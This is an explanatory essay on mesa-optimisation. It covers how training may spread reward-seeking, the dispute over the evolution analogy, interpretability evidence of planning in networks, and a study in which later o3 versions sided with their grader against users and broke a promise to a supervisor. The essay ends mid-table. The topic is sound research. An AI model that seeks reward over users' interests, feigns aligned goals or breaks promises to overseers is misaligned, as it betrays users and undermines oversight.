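A model's answers come from broader traits, such as a habit of checking its work or a tendency to think about how someone will grade it. These traits can spread through training as leg length spreads through a population of wolves. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several models and training set-ups. They especially want to know which pressures spread undesirable traits, so that developers can change the training and not just its results. The variety of the training may be one such pressure. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied reinforcement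 learning makes a model more likely to seek reward itself, a strategy that can work in many environments.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose that in each environment a model can succeed either with a trick that works only there or with a general strategy that works everywhere. Each trick starts 1,000 times as strong as the general strategy, and each round of training, which takes place in one environment, multiplies the strength of whatever succeeds there by 1.01. After 1,000 rounds in a single environment, the trick and the general strategy have grown equally, so the trick is still 1,000 times as strong. If the same 1,000 rounds are spread evenly over ten environments, each trick grows for only 100 rounds and becomes 2.7 times as strong as it was. The general strategy grows for all 1,000 rounds and becomes about 21,000 times as strong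 as it was, which makes it nearly eight times as strong as any trick. With 1,000 rounds spread evenly, the general strategy overtakes the tricks if there are at least four environments.

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning dominated by the end of training, however rare it was at the start, as long as the training was varied enough. The relation between the initial rarity and the variety needed was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

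These calculations depend on how much of what a model learns in one environment carries over to others. If the general strategy in the example above gained nothing outside the environment where it had just succeeded, it would have no advantage over the tricks. A reader of *Physics of RL* made this condition explicit, and added that some motives may spread because they improve quickly. A model that thinks about its reward might be bad at earning it at first, but might also be more likely to try better methods. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes the process as reinforcing both the skill behind a successful action and the motive that led to it, with both carrying over to other tasks according to how similar the tasks are.

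The outcome of training also depends on the starting point. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics and studies how the traits a model has before reinforcement learning affect those it has afterwards. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training can only assign reward to what a model tries. A motive that never appears in the model's answers cannot spread, just as selection cannot favour long legs in a population where every wolf has short ones.

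The important result for claim 5 is the effect of variety. Hubinger and colleagues expected varied tasks to favour systems that search, and planning is a plausible example of a strategy that works in many environments. Checking one's arithmetic is another, but it involves no objective beyond getting the sum right. The models of how traits spread explain why training can favour general strategies over narrow ones, but not which general strategy it will favour.

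## What the evolution example can show about trained systems

Claim 7, the conclusion of the elimination argument, is that evolution gives no reason to expect mesa-optimisers in trained networks. Whether this is right depends on what the example is for. Some people use human evolution only to prove that an outer search can produce an inner optimiser. Others use it as evidence that training is likely to produce one, or that the inner optimiser's goal will differ from whatever training scores. (A different claim, that competition between AI systems will itself act as natural selection on them, does not treat evolution as a model of training and can be left aside.)

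Evolution and training differ in many ways, so critics of the analogy can easily find one to cite. In the exchange with Fowler about definitions, Byrnes held that a difference matters only if it affects the inference someone is drawing. Engineers can learn about lift by testing a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel, for example, even though the model carries no passengers.

### Proof that it can happen

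The evolution example fails as an existence proof only if people do not search for ways to reach goals, or if natural selection did not produce their ability to do so. The elimination argument establishes neither claim. Even if selection only removed the poorly fitted and maximised nothing, it still resulted in people who search for ways to reach goals, for instance by comparing routes to the airport.

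One could object that if selection is not an optimiser, humans are not a case of one optimiser producing another. The LessWrong user TekhneMakre came to accept the premise of this objection in October 2023, during a written debate with Jacob Cannell published as *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* TekhneMakre had been arguing that humans are misaligned with evolution, but decided that evolution has no utility function, in the sense of a ranking of long-run futures that something plans to bring about. TekhneMakre kept a version of the argument, in which a process that selects strongly for X can produce a planner that pursues Y, and called this "selection-misalignment". This version requires a criterion of selection but not a goal, and training has such a criterion.

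Claim 6 creates a further problem for the elimination argument, which depends on training resembling selection. If training is similar enough to share selection's limitations, it should also be able to achieve what selection has achieved despite them. Dropping claim 6 avoids this problem, but then claims 1 to 5 have no bearing on training.

The existence proof is limited to showing that an outer search that scores only behaviour can produce an inner optimiser. It does not show that gradient descent can reach one by small steps from the random weights that engineers start with.

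### Evidence that it is likely

Human evolution is much weaker evidence that training will probably produce optimisers. Most species do not plan at all. We were also bound to find that evolution had produced at least one species of impressive planners, because only a species that can reason about evolution will ask how often such species arise. This would be true whether they arise on every planet with life or on one in a billion. Simpler planning in other animals would be better evidence, especially in animals whose ancestors separated from ours before either line could plan.

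The elimination argument defeats this use of the example only if it shows that training lacks whatever made planning worthwhile for some animals. But claims 1 to 4 apply to oak trees as much as to people, so they cannot explain why people plan and oak trees do not. The conditions that Hubinger and colleagues list, such as varied tasks and enough time to compute, are a better guide, and we have to check whether training meets them.

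One difference that passes Byrnes's test is how much information each process can store. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss it in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four letters, which takes two bits to store, so the genome comes to about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much.

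The difference supports Hubinger and colleagues' view that evolution was under more pressure than training to find compact general methods. Llama also performs only about 500 steps in sequence for each word it produces (126 layers of about four steps each). Yudkowsky and Soares made the "wild guess" that language models of 2024 were mostly huge collections of fairly shallow patterns. If so, training was less likely than evolution to produce general planners. But a model that writes out its reasoning can use its earlier words in later steps, so a thousand words allow up to half a million steps in sequence. In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that the newest models already seemed less shallow.

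Claim 7 is therefore nearly right about likelihood, since evolution alone provides little evidence. But the evidence is weak because planning evolved under particular conditions and we see only one history, and it would be just as weak if selection worked by choosing the best.

### Contraception and the case for different goals

The most disputed use of the example concerns goals. Yudkowsky and Soares set out the standard version in two 2022 essays, which Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. In their environment, this reliably produced descendants, though they could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. Their descendants can reason about it, but they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of fitness.

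Yudkowsky's explanation is that experience corrects beliefs and goals differently. Someone who misjudges the depth of a river gets wet, whatever they were trying to do, so every situation pushes towards accurate beliefs. Nothing similar corrects a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and the wrong behaviour elsewhere. Yudkowsky therefore expects that "capabilities generalize further than alignment", meaning that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than the goals its makers wanted it to have. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when the abilities carry over and the intended goals do not.

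Byrnes adds that people created the new situation themselves. They generated ideas, kept the good ones and built on them, which gave them options that no ancestor had, including contraceptives, ice cream and video games. An AI that could make discoveries in this way might also take itself outside the conditions it was trained for, without anyone moving it.

In *A lot of people want kids*, another page of the book's online material, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that people do still care about reproduction. Sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, whereas a man who wanted to spread his genes would pay the bank. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. In the most industrialised regions, births per woman fell from three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that makes a child immune to disease by replacing all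 the DNA in the child's cells with other machinery. They expect many parents would be delighted, which suggests that parents want children rather than copies of their genes.

The last example is the weakest. *the evolution argument sucks* points out that "gene" can mean either a stretch of DNA or a unit of inheritance, and that selection acts on the unit of inheritance. An animal could easily carry extra copies of its genome in every cell, but this wouldn't increase its fitness. If the replacement machinery passed on the parents' traits, the parents would still be spreading their genes in the second sense. The sperm bank example is harder to dismiss, since donation does pass on traits and few men are eager to donate.

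The elimination argument could defeat this use of the example in two ways. First, it could show that there was nothing for human goals to differ from. TekhneMakre's version of the example avoids this objection by comparing people's goals with what selection favoured, rather than with a goal held by evolution. Second, the argument could show that the difference came from some feature of selection that training lacks. The claim that selection only eliminates does not show this, because training that rewarded the best would also score behaviour rather than motives. Several critics of the example have looked for other such features.

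### Do people still want what selection favoured?

Kaj Sotala argued in 2023 that contraception is a bad example because people still pursue the things selection favoured. In his account, selection favours particular traits, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours them.

Sotala imagines breeding moths for a light colour. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 carry one and 16 carry none. The breeder lets all of the lightest group breed, three-quarters of the middle group and half of the darkest. The light variant then rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent of all copies of the gene. The light variant has the higher fitness, but it would be strange to say the breeder was optimising the moths for fitness, when the breeder only wanted light moths. The arithmetic is the same if birds, rather than a breeder, determine which moths survive. Predation by birds favoured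 dark peppered moths in England when soot blackened the cities, and light ones again when the air cleared.

Selection favoured many desires in people, and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. Foragers, who have to carry their small children, have always kept their families small, in some societies by killing or abandoning infants. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers recorded infanticide after 54 of 141 births. Farmers, whose children can work, have larger families. In Sotala's view, a couple who use contraception and stop at two children are weighing the same desires as foragers did. In a 2022 survey, 78 per cent of people had children or wanted them. Sotala concludes that an AI trained consistently towards one thing might keep to it better than people keep to reproduction, because selection never trained people towards one thing.

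A reader pointed out that lighter and darker moths both spread because they survived and reproduced better. When a breeder selects for a colour, that choice determines which moths are fit. In the wild, whichever colour helps moths survive in their surroundings becomes common. "Selection favours survival and reproduction" therefore predicts the change of colour when the soot clears, while "selection favours dark moths" does not. The reader also compared the changing target to a program that trains against itself, as Byrnes does with AlphaZero.

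Another reader pointed out that evolution could not select for fitness itself, only for traits that produced it. Traits that led to descendants in ancestral conditions spread, whatever their effects in other conditions. Training has the same limitation, because it cannot distinguish two goals that produce the same answers on every training example. This seems to be the best reply to Sotala's hope that a consistent target would make an AI's goals more reliable. The agent in Hubinger and colleagues' maze had a consistent target but could still have learned to seek red things instead of doors.

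The long reply also denied that familiar desires lead to familiar behaviour. A drive to breathe more or less fixes what the body does, but curiosity, altruism and the fear of death leave people to work out the method, and the method can change completely. People have always feared disease, but for most of history they could do little about it. Then, within a couple of centuries, they eradicated smallpox without needing any new desire.

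Sotala responded by separating two versions of the argument. In the weak version, a goal that had the intended effects in training may not have them in new conditions. In the strong version, we should expect its effects in new conditions to be unrecognisably different from the intended ones. Sotala accepted the weak version, rejected the strong one and admitted that the original essay had muddled the two. The reader thought the argument had only ever needed the weak version. Contraception supports the weak version, but it is poor support for the strong one when most people still want children and look after them.

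### Did modern people leave their training?

Pope objects to comparing modern people to an AI that has been deployed after training. Evolution shaped the genome, which sets a brain's rough layout, its method of learning and its built-in rewards. Each brain then learns for itself, and most of what it has learned is lost when it dies. Training a network, by contrast, shapes the learned content directly, and developers keep the result. People who use contraception today did their learning in the modern world, rather than first learning to live as foragers and then moving to a city. Pope therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as separate "training runs", and a difference between two training runs does not show how a single trained system will behave in new conditions.

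This difference affects the inference, but how much depends on how much of human motivation is learned. In an answer to the LessWrong question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes agreed that evolution is mostly designing a learning algorithm, but noted that other researchers, including Steven Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby, give learning a smaller role, and placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to them. Pope's description suits a person's ambitions or religion better than it suits the inherited taste for sweetness.

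Pope explains the sudden growth of human power by the same two-level arrangement. A brain that makes two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution takes one step. Before there was much culture, almost all of this learning was lost in each generation. If culture preserved even one part in 10,000 of it, people would accumulate knowledge roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution could change their genes (assuming that a brain's update is worth at least as much as one of evolution's). AI developers do not discard learning on this scale, so Pope sees no comparable gain for AI from preserving it. Pope accepts that progress could speed up abruptly for other reasons, such as AI systems contributing to AI research.

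In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz argued that it is hardly reassuring if a mind's goals depend on the details of its own training, because developers keep training more capable systems with new data and new methods. He also thought that AI systems that help to train their successors would resemble human culture quite closely. Finally, he argued that the evolution example must be evidence of something, since the opposite outcome would have been. If civilisation had developed through millions of years of steady progress, and people consciously worked for their genetic fitness, it would be "crazy" not to change our expectations about AI.

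Pope replied that the sudden growth was almost certain once culture began to preserve what people learned, whether or not optimisation generally tends to produce such jumps. If so, the growth is not evidence for or against that tendency.

A calculation suggests that both could be nearly right, and it applies to goals as well as to sudden growth. Suppose we initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that outer searches generally produce inner goals unlike their own criterion. Suppose also that human evolution was certain to produce such a mismatch if this general tendency exists, and 95 per cent likely to produce one for reasons peculiar to evolution if it doesn't. Observing the mismatch then raises the probability of the tendency from 50 to only 51.3 per cent (1 divided by 1.95), although observing no mismatch would have lowered it to zero. If we replace the 95 per cent with 50 per cent,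 observing the mismatch raises the probability to 67 per cent.

The dispute therefore depends on how surprising human goals would be if there were no general tendency, and they would probably not be very surprising. According to *the evolution argument sucks*, no genome could reliably build an adult who wants something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever environment the child grows up in, so evolution's failure to produce such an adult is not informative. Fitness also gives an animal no timely signal to learn from.

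Networks do not face the first obstacle. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that the language model Claude Opus 4.5 can define inclusive genetic fitness very well, whereas people took thousands of years to think of it. It also accepts that a model can have a concept without being motivated by it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with drunkenness, which a model can describe accurately without being drunk. A network may therefore be able to represent the goal its developers intended, but training may still give it a different goal that scores as well.

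### Is the human population a success?

Cannell reached the opposite conclusion from the same history. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and by that measure humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to turn species away from reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that died out as a result, but we do not. Condoms have existed in some form for at least 5,000 years, and the human population has grown enormously in that time. Cannell accepts that many individuals have no children, but thinks this is normal in any species and that only the total matters.

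Readers replied that selection favours gene variants that increase their share of the gene pool, not large populations. Like defection in the prisoner's dilemma, a variant can spread while lowering everyone's number of offspring, even if the species then dies out. They are right, and Cannell's figure measures something else. Cannell answered that the exact measure hardly matters, because humans score well on any reasonable one.

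TekhneMakre's stronger objection holds whichever measure one uses. People developed farming and medicine for their own purposes, and larger populations followed. Food, health and power are useful for almost any goal, so success in getting them does not show which goal someone has. To find out, we have to look at what people do when they can choose, and few choose to have as many children as possible. Cannell pointed to men who go to great lengths to donate sperm, sometimes committing crimes to do it. TekhneMakre agreed that these men probably count, but thought there were very few of them.

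They also disagreed about the future. TekhneMakre expected human choices to reduce genetic fitness greatly as technology improves. Cannell considered it circular to use a predicted failure as evidence of failure, while TekhneMakre replied that what people say they want today is already evidence. Falling birth rates do not settle this, because selection is still operating. For example, a tenth of the population might inherit a stronger wish for children and have a third more of them than everyone else. If children always took after their parents, this group would make up half the population in about eight generations, or roughly 200 years. Selection could eventually close the gap that contraception opened, but the contraceptive pill is less than 70 years old, and technology will keep changing in the meantime. Training corrects a network far faster, but only while training continues and only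 for mistakes that affect the score.

Cannell's comparison also requires many AI systems with varied goals, so that faults in some of them do not determine the outcome. If one system quickly took over the world, a closer comparison would be a single medieval person gaining control of everything by magic. Cannell put the chance that this person's world would still do reasonably well by genetic fitness at 50 to 90 per cent, and acknowledged that such odds would mean a high risk of catastrophe from AI.

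### Breeding and learning as closer comparisons

Some critics would replace natural selection with an analogy closer to training. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes dog breeding, because breeders choose both the selection criterion and the environment, as AI developers do. Dogs have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and respond warmly to human faces, and most breeds rarely attack people unless bred for aggression. The essay compares blaming people for not maximising fitness to blaming a language model for not maximising its reward. Developers care whether the model behaves as they intended, and a model that pursued reward for its own sake could be worse.

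Dogs are a somewhat encouraging example, but they have never had much power. The essay concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace us with more devoted owners. Breeding an animal for friendly behaviour does not determine what it would do with abilities that no breeder could test. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same problem in the human case. The essay presents networks as a more hopeful case than dogs because gradient descent adjusts every weight and can use human concepts.

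Learning within a lifetime may be an even closer comparison. A reader of *the evolution argument sucks* suggests treating the brain's reward system as the outer process and a person's learned values as the inner result, because brains and language models both learn by prediction and reward. Pope also prefers this comparison but doesn't think it is very informative.

If we treat the brain's reward system as the trainer, rather than natural selection, contraception is no longer an example of a mismatch, because sex with contraception still feels good. A better example is someone who refuses to try heroin for fear of coming to want it. That person is deliberately avoiding a large reward, so their learned goal differs from what the reward system reinforces, but most people would be glad of the difference. Whether there is a mismatch, and whether it is bad, therefore depends on which process we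 treat as the trainer.

### Where the participants stand now

Few participants have changed sides. The clearest changes came from TekhneMakre, who gave up the idea that evolution has a utility function, and Sotala, who accepted the weak version of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares kept the contraception example in 2025, but they now stress how different gradient descent is from natural selection, and recommend using biological analogies "with care". They think the differences make matters worse. The human genome is small, they argue, so real friendliness was simpler to encode than a complete guide to when to pretend, whereas a network has room for the complete guide.

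In a January 2025 review, Byrnes concluded that evolution is not a great analogy for AI development, but remained mostly pessimistic for other reasons. In the comments on the review, Byrnes explained that a robust motivation to be obedient could guide an AI in many new situations, but that the open question is whether training produces one. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Byrnes later agreed with about 90 per cent of the book while disputing some of its reasoning.

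Another reader of *the evolution argument sucks* thinks that critics treat the example as more central than it is. The underlying argument, which does not mention evolution, is that a low loss shows how well a network did in training but not how it did it, so we cannot safely infer what the network will do elsewhere without studying it further. Evolution is one piece of evidence for this argument, perhaps the best known. If claim 7 were entirely correct, the argument would lose that evidence, but we would still have to examine trained networks to find out whether they contain optimisers.

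## Evidence of search and planning inside trained networks

Researchers can record every number inside a trained network while it runs, and change any of them to see what effect this has. They can therefore look for inner optimisers directly, without relying on a comparison with evolution.

### What would count as an inner optimiser

To show that a network is an optimiser in the strict sense, researchers would have to find representations of several options in its internal activity, an evaluation of them, and a choice that depends on both. If they removed the representation of the winning option, the network should switch to the next best. If they changed the evaluation, it should choose a different option. A network that had only memorised a response to each situation would fail these tests, because it would contain no options to remove.

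In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use a similar standard. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

Researchers can look for plans by probing, which means trying to read a concept off a network's activity. The activity at any point in a network is a list of numbers. A linear probe scores each possible answer by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. For example, if the weights for "left" are 3 and −1 and those for "right" are −1 and 2, activity of (2, 1) scores 5 for left and 0 for right. Researchers fit the weights on cases where they know which way the network later moved, then test the probe on new cases.

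A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's output many steps ahead, although the task requires no planning.

Researchers use intervention to test whether the network uses the information, changing its activity and watching the output. They can set part of the activity to zero (ablation), replace it with activity recorded on another input (patching), or add numbers that push the network towards a particular answer (steering).

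### Networks that plan in Sokoban

Some of the clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a three-layer network that runs through its layers three times before each move. It learned by reinforcement over 250 million steps of play, with no built-in planning procedure or model of how the game works.

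For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers a layer holds for that square, yet both did far better than probes given the board itself. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and sometimes changed when the first version was blocked. The decoded routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving.

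The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. To steer it onto the long one, they added the probe's numbers for "never" to squares on the short route, and the numbers for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer, the network took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of the levels that tested the player's path, and in 56 to 81 per cent of those that tested the path of a box. Adding random numbers of similar size had this effect in only 4 to 34 per cent of levels.

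Bush and colleagues' evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct, because it is mainly examples in which the network seems to abandon a bad route. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found out more by examining the weights of a similar network. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. A high number in one of the "right" channels means a box on that square will go right when the player pushes it.

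The weights between these channels extend a path one square at a time. At an obstacle, the number becomes negative, and the same weights carry the negative value back along the path, erasing the last few steps and letting another route emerge. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues classed 59 of the channels as storing paths. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step caused a 57.6 per cent drop in the share of levels the network solved, while doing the same to the other 37 channels caused a drop of 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. When the researchers strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only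 on boards of 10 by 10. They found the same kind of mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

The network comes close to meeting the strict definition, because it builds possible routes, discards blocked ones, and acts on the rest. Its objective is harder to locate, because no single number inside it represents success. The aim of getting boxes to targets seems to lie in the weights that start paths at boxes and targets and select the strongest path. The interventions changed the network's plans but did not give it a different aim.

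In Sokoban, gradient descent can reach a planner by small steps from random weights, a possibility the evolution example left open. The game also has the variety that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour search, since every level needs a different solution. But the network's design suits the game unusually well, because its memory is laid out like the board and it has time to repeat its calculations. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic system can learn to plan in a generic environment.

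### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a hand-written search procedure that tries out moves and replies. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network also looks ahead by itself, in the single pass it needs to propose a move. It could instead have learned rules about the current position, such as recognising a knight's double attack by its shape.

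The researchers used puzzles with one clearly best line of play and changed each position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece. They then ran the network on the original position, replacing its activity for one square at a time with its activity from the altered position. The network gave the best move a much lower probability when the replaced activity was for a square where a later move in the winning line would land. Cutting a single connection that carried information from the player's second move back to the first also had a large effect. Probes could identify the player's second move before the network had made the first.

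Cruz (2025) extended this result in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reporting that the same network can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several lines of play. Considering several lines is closer to search than following a single one. But how far the network looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

The network does not always play the move its look-ahead finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 similar ones that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles led to checkmate.

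Tests devised by Jenner and colleagues showed that look-ahead worked normally in the forgotten puzzles. In 87 per cent of these puzzles, the winning line included a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the network's last layers increasingly favour safe positions. When they steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

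The network has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. So a network can contain both options and an evaluation without these determining what it does.

### Learning algorithms inside transformers

Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, may contain a different kind of optimiser. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald and colleagues, 2023) proposed that training a transformer to predict the next item in a sequence makes it run a form of gradient descent as it processes the sequence. The transformer would fit a small temporary model to the items so far and use it to predict the next one. Von Oswald and colleagues took the term "mesa-optimization" from Hubinger and colleagues.

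Suppose the sequence pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the transformer has to predict the number paired with 3. The temporary model is y = wx, with w starting at 0, and its loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The gradient at w = 0 is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. One step of size 0.2 moves w to 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6. The transformer's own weights stay the same, and the temporary model exists only in its activations.

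Von Oswald and colleagues showed that simplified transformers can in theory optimise a loss of this kind. Whether training leads them to do so depends on the data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a certain condition on the data, a trained transformer learns to take one step of gradient descent on a problem like this, but that in general it will not perform ordinary gradient descent.

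These results are about mesa-optimisation in a rather mild sense. The temporary model's objective is to fit the sequence, which is much the same as what training rewards and does not involve comparing actions. A single step from a fixed starting point is also just a formula. In the example, the answer is 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) × 3, which we could describe without mentioning optimisation.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

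In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes selects a rhyme before writing the line that will end with it, even though language models write one word at a time. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activity representing "rabbit" was already present at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model more often ended on another rhyme and changed the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

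The Anthropic team also inserted words that did not fit. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, notes that the inserted word appeared in the new line in 70 per cent of 25 poems, but that the team found activity for planned words in only about half the poems it studied. Outside researchers could not repeat the experiment because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. Several groups have since looked for the same activity in open models.

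Hanna and Ameisen's results depend partly on what they count as planning. They require the model to have an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They tested five Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it should have. Its activity already represented "accountant" before it wrote "an", and "an" became less likely when the researchers erased this activity. Smaller models had weaker versions of the same mechanism, and often chose the right article when the researchers amplified it.

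The models did much less planning in rhyming couplets. Steering a larger model's activity at the end of the first line could change the rhyme of the second, at best about 40 per cent of the time. But the model did not choose the words before the rhyme to lead up to it. While steered, it was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the words it had originally written as after those it wrote under steering.

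Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they calculated the average difference in its activity between lines ending in each rhyme, and added 1.5 times this difference to its activity at the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words before it. They then removed the first line and had the model fill in the last word of the second. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the second line must have been leading up to it. They conclude that planning of this kind is universal in language models of this size.

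In most of these models, however, steering worked only on the last word of the first line. Steering there may just change how the model represents the word it has to rhyme with. A model that attends back to "fright" as needed could favour phrases that lead to "night" without having chosen "night" in advance.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) separated these possibilities by comparing the activity at the last word with the activity at the line break after it. In the largest model of each of three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at each of these two positions with activity from a line that called for a different rhyme. The table gives the percentage of completions that switched to the other rhyme.

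| Model | Changed at the last word | Changed at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. In that model, five attention heads (components that move information from one word to another) carried most of the rhyme information there. The other large models contained the same information but apparently didn't use it, so interventions are needed to avoid mistaking the presence of information for its use. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, but Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break works well only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B.

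Jacopin got a similar negative result with two small models. Changing their activity just before the rhyming word could redirect the rhyme, but in later experiments, changes at the line break had no effect. Jacopin first presented the work as a replication of Anthropic's finding and corrected this in July 2026.

Open models therefore often contain information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but few use it as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. None of these models is near the frontier of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improves with model size, so stronger models may well plan more. Even in Claude, the search covers just a few candidate words, and the objective is only to find one that rhymes and makes sense.

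### Search written out in words

The searches described so far take place inside the network, where only probing and intervention can reveal them. A reasoning model can also search in the text it writes. It can write out an approach, check it, find a mistake and try another, and each word it writes becomes input for the next. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, which corrects itself in this way.

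If we treat the network and its written reasoning as one system, it meets the strict definition more clearly than the rhyming does, because the options and the reasons for preferring one of them are written out. The network also doesn't need to do much search in any single pass. If it could only propose a next step and judge the last one, it could still carry out a long search by doing so thousands of times.

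However, the written reasoning may not determine the answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and others, who nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote explanations justifying them. The choice came before the reasoning that seemed to lead to it. We can test this as before, by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

Reinforcement learning may also encourage planning within the network. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model that learns from existing text is penalised little for failing to plan. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still receives "an" as input for the next word, which makes "accountant" easy to predict. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own writing, so it has to continue from its mistakes.

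### Whether a network has a goal of its own

A network can search without pursuing a goal its designers would object to. The Sokoban network, for example, plans in order to solve the puzzles it was trained to solve. An unintended objective is hard to detect when it leads to the same behaviour as the intended one.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish two such objectives. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. The model might learn to do what its developers or users want, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. The researchers change what the model believes to test which objective it has learned.

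They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. A second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then write code, and the researchers calculate

(rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A).

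If the first rate is 80 per cent and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in favour of the grader. A negative gap would favour the users. The documents have to give the grader and the users conflicting preferences, because a helpful model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too. To test the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party, and the method usually identified that party. It did worst with the model trained to please users.

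They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the documents described a conflict between any two of the other parties, how far the models favoured one over the other changed much less. So the models had not simply become more responsive to documents about what people want.

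In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it could complete its task only by using it. In one condition the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other they said the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
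|---|---|---|
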